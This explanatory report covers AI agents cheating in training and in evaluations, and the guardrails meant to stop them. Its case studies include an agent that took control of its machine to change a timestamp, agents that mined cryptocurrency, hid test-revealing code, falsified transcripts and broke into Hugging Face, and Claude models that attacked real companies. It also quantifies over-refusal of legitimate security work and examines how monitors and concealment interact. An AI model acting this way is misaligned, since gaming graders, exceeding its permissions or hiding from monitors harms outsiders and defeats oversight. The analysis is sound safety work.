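OpenAI found an example when it looked back at the training of the models in the July incident. A task told an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and make its "updated" time read noon on April 22, 2025. The site had no control for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unusually wide privileges, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time there. It received a positive reward for this, so the engineers, who presumably wanted to teach it to use a website, taught it to take over a computer when the website lacked a feature it needed.

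OpenAI reports that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also says that some shortcuts are welcome, so it is hard to separate them from cheating in training. That is a reason for somebody to decide which shortcuts are allowed for each task, which takes a lot of work when a developer trains on a very large number of tasks.

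*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how an agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning. Its tasks required neither action. The researchers traced the activity to ROME after the company's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They regard both actions as side effects of training an agent to use tools freely.

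The account of the episode is short and comes from the developer itself, so it is hard to judge whether mining ever helped ROME to score well. It may have had nothing to do with the reward. The first warning came from the firewall and not from the measurements of training progress, because a grader that checks only whether a task is finished does not measure stolen computing time. ROME's scores could have improved steadily throughout.

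### The highest honest score

On some benchmarks, no honest agent can get a perfect score. ExploitGym may be one of them, since 198 of its 898 tasks are unsolved. If all 198 are impossible, the highest score an honest agent could get is 700/898, or about 78 percent.

Now suppose a manager sets a target of 85 percent. The agent needs 764 successes, but only 700 of the tasks can be solved honestly, so at least 64 successes would have to come from cheating or from a grader's mistake. A more realistic agent that could solve 600 of the possible tasks would need 164. More skill or computing time cannot bring that number below 64, and an agent that keeps trying after it has solved all the tasks it can has only illegitimate routes left to explore.

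The calculation assumes that all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, but some may only be very difficult, and next year's model may solve them. If 100 of them turned out to be possible, the ceiling would rise to 800/898, or 89 percent, and the target of 85 percent would be legitimate. The honest ceiling could also be lower than 78 percent. A model can get a correct answer dishonestly, so some of the 700 tasks counted as solved might also be impossible.

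A company that does not know the ceiling can instead count the tasks with a confirmed honest solution and treat a score above that number as a reason to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. It could also plant a few tasks that it knows to be impossible and count any success on them as cheating. But such tasks give persistent agents a reason to attack their surroundings, as the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym apparently did.

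Impossible tasks also arise by accident. In a training run on May 8, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using several linked documents, which it could not open because it had no internet access. The agent reasoned about the problem for a long time and then tried to break into the shared software service to get online. OpenAI says that it tries to repair such tasks, but that unstable systems, small configuration errors and the scale of training make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended.

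The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar mistake. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that AISI had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

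### How far cheating and faulty tests move the results

The clearest evidence that how evaluators treat cheating can decide a result comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some intermediate submissions, for example, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests it would face.

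METR calculated the horizon in three ways. Its usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks no longer had any data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the usual figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this as nearly seven full working weeks.

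None of these treatments is plainly right. Recording a failure may understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to work out the answer it stole. Recording a success credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempt out probably changes the mix of tasks in the test, because agents are likely to cheat more on some than on others. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests partly on evidence from the company being evaluated.

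AISI looked for cheating in its own hacking tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. The model may hack only within a defined scope. AISI tested five models, according to CyberScoop: GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview from Anthropic. All five tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts.

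More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. If so, a developer can influence how often its models cheat. Asking the models was a poor check because they did not reliably admit to the attempts and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

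These rates are not directly comparable with METR's. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task disallows, while AISI also counts any action outside the task's scope that serves as a shortcut. Their tasks and instructions also differ, and METR believes the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

A test can also fail an agent that did good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and its grader runs automatic tests on the agent's code. OpenAI prepared the set in 2024 by having software developers screen the problems. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in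 training, and concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

With both faults present, an agent that writes correct code in its own way may fail a flawed test that another agent passes because it remembers the original solution. Among the top models, whose scores are often close together, differences in score may therefore reflect memory more than skill. The human screening in 2024 did not prevent this. In 2026 OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems from Scale AI. A company that moves to a newer benchmark should expect to repeat such checks.

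### Measurement, targets and release decisions

A company can use the same benchmark to learn about a system, to set a goal for its staff or to decide whether to release the system. The consequences of an error depend on the use.

When a company scores its agent only to learn how good it is, an error in the score leaves the company with a mistaken belief. This can be harmless for a while, and a later test may correct it. The company can also report its uncertainty, as METR did, instead of a single number.

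A target gives people a reason to prefer some errors to others. Staff who have to reach 85 percent can allow the agent more attempts, remove tasks that look broken or tune the agent to this particular test. Each change may be justified, but staff will look harder for broken tasks among the failures than among the successes, so removing them will tend to raise the score. The pressure to raise it is greater if their pay depends on it. If the target is above the highest score that can be reached honestly, even conscientious staff can meet it only through errors.

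A release threshold turns a score into an action that affects people outside the company. Suppose the phone company will use its agent to handle 40,000 complaints a year if the agent solves 90 percent in testing. If the test overstates performance and the real figure is 80 percent, 4,000 more customers a year than expected will have unsolved complaints. An error of the same size in the other direction would keep a good agent out of use, which also costs money but is easier to reverse.

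For a test of dangerous abilities, the more harmful error is usually a score that is too low. If a developer required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them with a score of 11.3 hours, but would with a score of 71 or 270. METR's usual rule makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do. It is less cautious for a developer worried about harm, because a model that breaks into a hidden test has shown some skill at breaking into systems. The developer should decide how to count cheating before it sees the results, so that the people who want to release the model can't choose the convenient number afterwards.

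Using one benchmark for all of this is risky, because once staff have spent months raising a score, it is a poor guide to whether the system is ready. A company can reserve a separate set of tasks for the release decision and hide them from the people who build the agent. These tasks will also lose their value if the company reuses them often enough, since the builders learn something from every failed attempt.

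### Controls on objectives

Every important objective needs a named owner who can explain the whole chain, from the business aim to the instruction the agent receives. Many people approve OpenAI's Model Spec, which brings in many kinds of expertise, but when a model learns something the document forbids, each approver may assume that someone else was watching the rewards. At the phone company, the owner might be the head of customer service, who would have to know that the grader reads the case status and that the agent can change it. An owner at a company that deploys another developer's model cannot see the developer's rewards, but can at least ask the vendor what kinds of cheating it found in testing, and repeat some tests when the vendor changes the model.

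Someone who did not build the grader, and whose own targets do not depend on it, should review it. The reviewer can test it by trying to earn full marks without doing the work. They should also read a sample of transcripts, particularly those with the highest scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and also uses an AI monitor. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. Automatic searches make the task manageable but miss things, so reviewers need both methods.

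An outside evaluation may be only partly independent. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it. METR says that this review was informally understood to be a check for confidential material and that it changed none of METR's conclusions. METR still tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. A board that receives an outside review should ask who could have stopped or altered it.

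METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to catch it. It would worry more if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean either that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. The reviewer can test the detection method with known examples of cheating, as AISI did when it estimated how many cases its monitor missed.

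Before a company uses a task, someone should confirm that it can be solved within the rules. The simplest proof is a worked solution that passes the grader, produced in the same environment and with the same tools and network access that the agent will have. This check would probably have exposed the problem with OpenAI's spreadsheet task, because the person solving it could not have opened the links either. Engineers need to repeat the check whenever they change the environment. It can be expensive, and a task at the limit of human knowledge may have no known solution. In that case, the company can label the task as unconfirmed, leave it out of staff targets and limit how long an agent may work on it. It can also give credit to an agent that reports being stuck, provided the grader checks that the agent made a real attempt. Otherwise, an agent could earn credit by giving up without trying.

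A log of changes makes it possible to compare scores over time. OpenAI already keeps one for its written specification. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a public repository for new versions and for some of the prompts OpenAI uses to test them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record smaller revisions, such as an August 18 section on being clear about the model's capabilities and limits. The stages after the specification need a log at least as much, though a company will have good reasons to keep it private. Each entry should give the date, the reason for the change, who approved it, and what changed in the tasks, grader, reward or instructions.

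The company should also run the old system through the new grader when it can. Suppose the phone company starts counting a complaint as solved if the customer does not reply within seven days. The reported success rate might jump from 70 to 85 percent, even though the same agent is sending the same messages. A director who saw only the monthly chart would think the agent had improved.

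## How forbidden paths are ruled out

A good grader makes cheating less rewarding, but it doesn't stop an agent from doing harm while working toward an answer. A company needs guardrails to prevent that harm, such as a rule that agents must never enter a system the company does not own or have permission to use. The July attack on Hugging Face is a clear example of what this rule forbids.

A company can try to enforce this rule in at least six places.

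| Layer | What it acts on | Who usually maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's habits, before anyone gives it a job | The developer's research staff |
| Written instructions | How the model understands a particular job | The developer for general rules, the deployer for its own |
| Classifiers | The text of requests and answers | The developer's safety staff |
| Permissions and network limits | What the agent's actions can reach | Security engineers at the company running the agent |
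| Monitoring | The record of what the agent wrote and did | Safety and security staff at that company |
| Shutdown | Agents that are already running | On-call responders at that company |

### How each layer fails

Training can make a model less inclined to break into other people's systems, but it fails when the model learns the rule and gives it too little weight. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the July agents' awareness that Hugging Face was out of bounds very rarely limited what they did, and that the scruples they did act on could be oddly selective. One agent, working from a computer that agents had already hijacked, asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first agent complied.

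The rule also exempts systems the company has permission to use, so a model has to learn who can give permission. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its task did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is also expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task and give credit for stopping safely when the task is broken.

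Written instructions can name the systems that an agent may enter for a particular job. They fail if they are vague, and the word "permission" is less precise than it seems. Some of the July agents used public websites that store pasted text or take screenshots of web pages. In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) counted these cases separately from break-ins because the agents had not compromised the sites or anyone's account. But the sites' owners had not agreed to help with an attack. Clearer wording would settle such cases, though it would not have restrained the agents that understood the limit and ignored it.

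A classifier usually can't determine who owns the system a request is about. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for security weaknesses, which could be a routine check or the start of a break-in. OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But because ExploitGym is a hacking test, the classifiers would presumably have flagged the assigned work as well as the attack, and so would have prevented the incident mainly by blocking the test itself.

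Permissions and network limits restrict what an agent can reach, whatever it intends. They fail when something an agent is permitted to use can do more than its owner realised. OpenAI's agents were allowed to use a service for installing software, and they got out through it. METR explains that the service also did not keep its users' activity separate, so each agent could notice that others were at work. An engineer would not have seen either problem from a permissions list that said software installation was allowed.

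Monitoring can't prevent the first violation unless it is fast enough to catch the preparations. It fails if nobody switches it on, as happened in July, or if nobody acts on the alarm. An agent may also tamper with the record. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different copies of the record. Either way, a company should keep a copy that the agent cannot write to. It also should not expect agents to report each other. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

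Shutdown fails when responders hesitate or cannot find everything that is running. Some accidental evidence suggests that shutdown works when it happens. Early on July 12, many of the attacking agents stopped at about the same time. By then, the eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped. METR thinks some outside process killed them, but doesn't know which. Activity had already fallen a good deal when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

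OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have helped that day only if someone had classed the alert as severe.

### OpenAI's tests of its production guardrails

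After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. It compared a bare research setup with the setups customers use, which come with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and a harness (the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions). OpenAI found that using the system prompt and harness from either ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product, could reduce the propensity to compromise infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the baseline.

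OpenAI also replayed some of the July runs through its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of those runs.

OpenAI ran these tests itself afterwards and describes them as partly preliminary. METR did not check them, because confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its investigation. The wording "can drop" also suggests a favourable case rather than an average. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which change caused the drop.

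Even after a 100-fold reduction, the risk depends on the number of agents. If the reduction had applied evenly to the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have joined. Seven agents might never have built up the shared knowledge that the attack depended on, but a single capable agent might have found a way in alone. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents needs a far lower failure rate per agent than a company that runs ten.

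The auto-review result has a different weakness. When the system flags a risky action, it either blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it. Asking works for a programmer at a desk, but nobody is there to ask during a large overnight test, so the system would have to block by default. Even then it would miss some risky actions, since it flagged most but not all of them.

Still, the tests are good evidence that the missing guardrails mattered, because the same models behaved much better with instructions and software that OpenAI already had.

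### Penalties and constraints

A developer that wants to train a model to follow the rule can put it into the mathematics of training in two ways. Let R be the reward for completing tasks and C the amount of rule-breaking, measured for example as unauthorised entries per 1,000 tasks. The developer can subtract a penalty:

maximise R − λC

Or it can impose a constraint:

maximise R subject to C ≤ d

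Here λ is the penalty for a violation and d is the most rule-breaking the developer will accept. For the rule "never enter", d is zero. A penalty still allows a break-in if the gain is large enough, while a constraint rules it out whatever the gain.

Some simple numbers show how large a penalty may have to be. Suppose a forbidden route succeeds 90 percent of the time and an honest one 10 percent, and that success earns 100. Cheating is then worth 90 on average and honesty 10. If the developer catches 5 percent of cheating and applies a penalty P each time, honesty pays only when:

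90 − 0.05P < 10, so P > 1,600

The penalty has to exceed 16 times the reward for success. If the developer caught half of all cheating, a penalty above 160 would be enough. If it caught only 1 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 8,000. If a caught agent scored zero, with no further penalty, the developer would have to catch more than 89 percent of cheating for honesty to score better on average. This arithmetic illustrates the incentive and does not describe how a model reasons, because training strengthens whatever behaviour has scored well, even if the model calculates nothing.

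Very large penalties also cause problems. Suppose P is 1,700 and the monitor wrongly accuses honest agents once in 100 attempts. An honest agent then loses 17 on average, which is more than the 10 it earns, so it would do better not to try. A large penalty also makes hiding more valuable. If an agent finds a way to reduce its chance of being caught from 5 percent to 1 percent, cheating is worth 73 again. Many of the July agents put great effort into this kind of concealment.

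Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements, partly for the sake of accountability. A team that raises the limit d has openly relaxed the rule, while lowering the penalty weight λ also relaxes it but can pass for routine tuning. A director can also understand "no more than zero unauthorised entries", but can't interpret a penalty weight of 0.3 without knowing the scale of everything else in the reward.

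They also show that some limits have no matching penalty. Suppose a bank will accept wrongly declining up to 2 percent of honest customers, and its fraud model has three settings:

| Setting | Fraud prevented | Honest customers declined |
|---|---|---|
| Off | $0 | 0% |
| Cautious | $3 million | 2% |
| Aggressive | $20 million | 10% |

If wrongful declines are limited to 2 percent, the bank picks the cautious setting. It would never pick that setting under a penalty for each percentage point of wrongful declines, because the aggressive setting is best when the penalty is below $2 million a point and switching the model off is best when it is above that.

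This difficulty matters less for a rule that allows no violations, because a heavy enough penalty can in principle eliminate them. Measurement is a bigger problem, and it affects constraints too. If the developer detects 5 percent of break-ins, a model that commits 20 per 1,000 tasks will appear to commit only one. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. They also consider penalties suitable for preferences that a company is willing to trade off. Politeness in a complaints agent might be one such preference.

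A model still has to learn a constraint applied in training, and as with other training, it is uncertain what the model has learned. A network that blocks connections to outside computers imposes the same kind of limit without relying on the model to comply or on anyone to detect a violation.

### Outcomes, means and lists

The rule about other people's systems bans an outcome: an agent ending up inside a system without permission. A company could also ban particular means, such as exploiting a software flaw, but that ban would not obviously cover logging in with a working password. OpenAI found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also got into four accounts on four other services, using credentials left exposed online. The rule covers those logins because it bans entry without permission, whatever the means.

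Bans on means are easier to enforce, however, because software can often check an action before it happens. The phone company might decide that no complaint should be closed while the customer still has the problem. That is the right rule, but the database can't detect whether a customer's broadband is working, although it can block the closing of a case that nobody has opened. A sensible company would ban the outcome, so that the ban also covers new tricks, and then enforce as much of it as possible through checks on means.

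Those checks can use a ban-list, which allows everything not on it, or an allow-list, which refuses everything not on it. The second approach is called default denial. The phone company's agent may need the complaints database, the billing system, the engineers' calendar and outgoing email. An allow-list with those four entries is short enough for a manager to read, whereas a ban-list would have to include every other system the agent could reach.

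A missing entry on an allow-list is also more likely to get corrected than one on a ban-list, because the agent can't do its job and a colleague complains the same morning. If somebody forgets an entry on a ban-list, the agent can do something harmful and perhaps nobody notices for weeks.

### Can a company rule out what it has not thought of?

Critics of prohibitions can fairly object that no list will ever be complete. The July agents exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, so nobody could have listed those routes in advance. More capable agents will probably find more such routes.

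The usual reply is that default denial and limited permissions do not require a complete list of forbidden paths. If an agent can reach only four systems, the company does not have to anticipate every way it could misuse the others. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from its own incident and calls "least privilege" (giving each account only the access it needs) "as vital as ever".

The July incident supports this reply only in part. OpenAI's agents already had a very short allow-list, and they got out through the service on it. With default denial, a company does not have to list everything harmful, but it still has to know everything that each permitted item can do. That is a smaller job, and engineers can test the result, but OpenAI had tested its sandbox and missed the flaws. Its new design puts separate network controls around each service in case it fails.

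Limited permissions also don't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. The complaints agent must be able to close cases, so no allow-list will stop it from closing them unread. This matters less for the rule about other people's systems, since that rule concerns which systems an agent may access.

Tight limits have drawbacks too. OpenAI said in July that its strict new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". In late August it reported that some research was slowly resuming, while other work still needed upgrades. Limits can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. OpenAI found that models probed their surroundings most when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. A company that removes an agent's access should therefore also remove the tasks that depend on it, or give the agent an acceptable way to stop.

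### Refusals that hinder defenders

Guardrails also hindered Hugging Face's responders, whereas the attacking agents were running with their classifiers off. The responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' guardrails blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines.

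An earlier experiment suggests that this was not a freak event. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them. These figures count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, and they do not measure current products.

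Students who said they were authorised were refused more often than the rest, at 21.8 percent against 11.6 percent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models had learned to associate such claims with attackers. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate for that group fell to 13.7 percent. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

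Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes that developers judge a request by its technical content, weighing its value to attackers against its value to defenders, and give little weight to stated intent. That would make refusals more consistent, but it would not have clearly helped Hugging Face, because its logs contained the same commands an attacker would use and the technical content did not show who was asking.

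OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme deals with that more directly by giving approved security teams greater access. It is in effect an allow-list of people. The limitation is that a defender needs to be on the list before the emergency, whereas OpenAI added Hugging Face after the attack.

Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves, though it does not regard its experience as an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen credentials and attack data inside the company, as it did for Hugging Face. But the company then gives up the provider's classifiers and monitoring, and has to supply the permissions, logs and means of shutdown itself.

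## Turning guardrails off for research, and what must replace them

Developers also turn classifiers off deliberately when they test a model without its guardrails, as OpenAI did in July 2026. They have a sound reason for doing so, but they have sometimes turned off more guardrails than that reason justifies.

### Why developers run models without guardrails

Testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. Suppose a model could complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but a classifier blocks nine in ten of its attempts. It would score about 6. A developer that mistook this score for the model's full ability might release it with light safeguards, and an attacker who got past the classifier would then control a model that could complete 60 of the tasks.

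The developer also needs the true figure to decide how strong the safeguards should be. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in 50 may be good enough if the model can only repeat attacks that criminals already know. But it is far too weak if the model can break into a bank on its own, because an attacker who tries 50 times will probably get through.

Guardrails can hide how a model tends to behave as well as what it is able to do. In 2026, Claude models attacked real companies during tests. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. That would have protected the companies, but Anthropic would not have learned how far one of its models would go in attacking them.

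These reasons justify removing a guardrail only if the guardrail would change the test result. For example, a classifier that blocks hacking lowers a model's hacking score, but a firewall around the test network doesn't unless the tasks need the internet.

Some research doesn't need real systems. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 80 environments in which cheating was rewarded. In later tests, a second language model made up the result of every action. The trained model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved less badly in the same simulations. The drawback of this method is that a model that suspects it is in a simulation may act differently outside one.

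### The case against some tests

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who would allow reinforcement learning only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. If that guarantee is hard to give, he considers that the developer's problem. He was writing about training, but the argument is at least as strong for a hacking test with the classifiers off.

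The number of runs supports his caution. Anthropic points out that hacking tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. If one run in 10,000 ends in a real break-in, a programme of 5,000 runs has about a 39 percent chance of causing at least one.

The usual reply is that a developer that skips the test still has a dangerous model and knows less about it. This is persuasive if the developer is about to release the model or give it to its own staff. It is much weaker if the developer could leave the model switched off for another month or already plans to apply its strictest safeguards whatever the score.

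Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He would accept some interference if the developer could easily pay for the possible damage and did pay, but not if the damage could be unlimited. This rule is reasonable for a known risk but hard to apply here, because the developer runs the test partly to find out how much damage the model could do.

Developers have accepted part of the case against testing. After its incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while staff checked its safeguards on smaller runs. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, not just before release, for models at the "Critical" danger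 level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company is now rewriting its safety rules.

Both companies postponed the work and restarted most of it once they had new controls. Postponement is easier to defend than either extreme. A test is considered too dangerous until particular protections are in place, which gives the people who want the result a reason to build them.

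### Tests that reached real companies

One outside partner built all the tests involved in Anthropic's four incidents. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario, a target computer and a secret piece of text to find on it. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude could get online without any ingenious escape. Anthropic ran the models without the usual hacking safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

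In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI did not block. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

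Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts after concluding that it was working on a copy of the whole internet, and stopped after identifying the accounts as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped by chance. In the remaining case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations after it could not abort its task.

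At first Anthropic thought the four incidents were closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. But when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that it lacked permission. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. It still says proper isolation would have prevented all four.

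Both explanations can be right. The misconfiguration gave the models access to real targets, and their training influenced what they did with that access. For a company deciding whether to switch off a guardrail, the configuration matters more in the short term because engineers can check it before a test begins. Nobody can yet check a model's judgement with the same confidence. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5.

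On August 4, the UK's AISI reported a different kind of incident, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during testing. A check for accidental connections would not have helped, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. eWeek reports that Meta has also disclosed that a model reached real organisations during testing.

Anthropic was slow to discover its own cases. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident then known dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in. Casar also complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

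Later findings strengthen that complaint. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed the January case, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The second search was thorough, but searching months later cannot protect a company whose records a model has deleted.

### What counts as a replacement

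A compensating control is a safeguard that covers the risk left by a missing one. Auditors have long used the idea. In a small firm, one person may both approve and pay the bills, which makes theft easy, but the owner can compensate by reading every bank statement. Under American auditing rules, such a check counts only if it is precise enough to catch an error that matters. A review that would catch a missing $1 million but not a missing $1,000 does not replace a control that caught both.

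The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers businesses that handle card data, has a more detailed test. A company may use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. In version 4.0.1, published in 2024, the control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, go "above and beyond" the other requirements, and address the additional risk of leaving the original one unmet. Earlier versions required the control to be "commensurate with" that risk. Version 4 also added a rule that a compensating control cannot make up for a past lapse.

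A developer reduces safeguards for a test run when a guardrail would distort the measurement. The developer then has to identify what the guardrail was for and choose a replacement that serves the same purpose. A hacking classifier, for example, is meant to prevent a model's skill from harming outsiders, and so is a network with no route to the internet. A confidentiality agreement with the testers may be worth having for other reasons, but it doesn't provide that protection.

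A classifier acts before the harm, so reviewing transcripts a week later is a poor substitute. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a good replacement because the model can still attack its assigned target, so the score still measures hacking ability.

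Developers seem most likely to fail the "above and beyond" condition. Suppose a company normally tests its models in a sandbox with the classifiers on, then switches the classifiers off and lists the sandbox as the compensating control. The sandbox was already there, so the company has gone from two protections to one. Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Under the card standard, an existing control can count if the rules require it elsewhere but not for the item in question. Likewise, a developer could count the strict network isolation it uses for customer data if it extended that isolation to a test that never had it.

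The replacement safeguards should also be stronger when the added risk is greater. That risk depends on the model's ability and on the number and length of the runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Containing an older model during hour-long tests is weak evidence that a sandbox will contain a newer model for a day and a half.

Under the rule about past lapses, replays like the one OpenAI ran on its July records don't count as reassurance, because a monitor added afterwards protected nobody at the time. For the same reason, an approval written after a test has begun cannot cover the hours the test has already run.

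The comparison with card security is limited because AI developers have no agreed list of requirements like the published one a card assessor works from. Each company therefore has to write down its normal guardrails before anyone can judge whether a replacement adds to them.

### Why three layers may be little better than one

Suppose a test has three layers of protection, and each fails on one in every 100 occasions when a model challenges it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability:

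0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

Now suppose the layers share a weakness that defeats all of them at once, and that it occurs on one occasion in 1,000. The probability of complete failure becomes:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

The company should expect about ten complete failures over 10,000 challenges. With independent layers, it would have a 1 percent chance of even one. The table shows the effect of adding layers.

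| Number of layers | Complete failure if independent | Complete failure with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would reduce the risk by about a tenth of one percent, while making the shared weakness half as common would roughly halve it.

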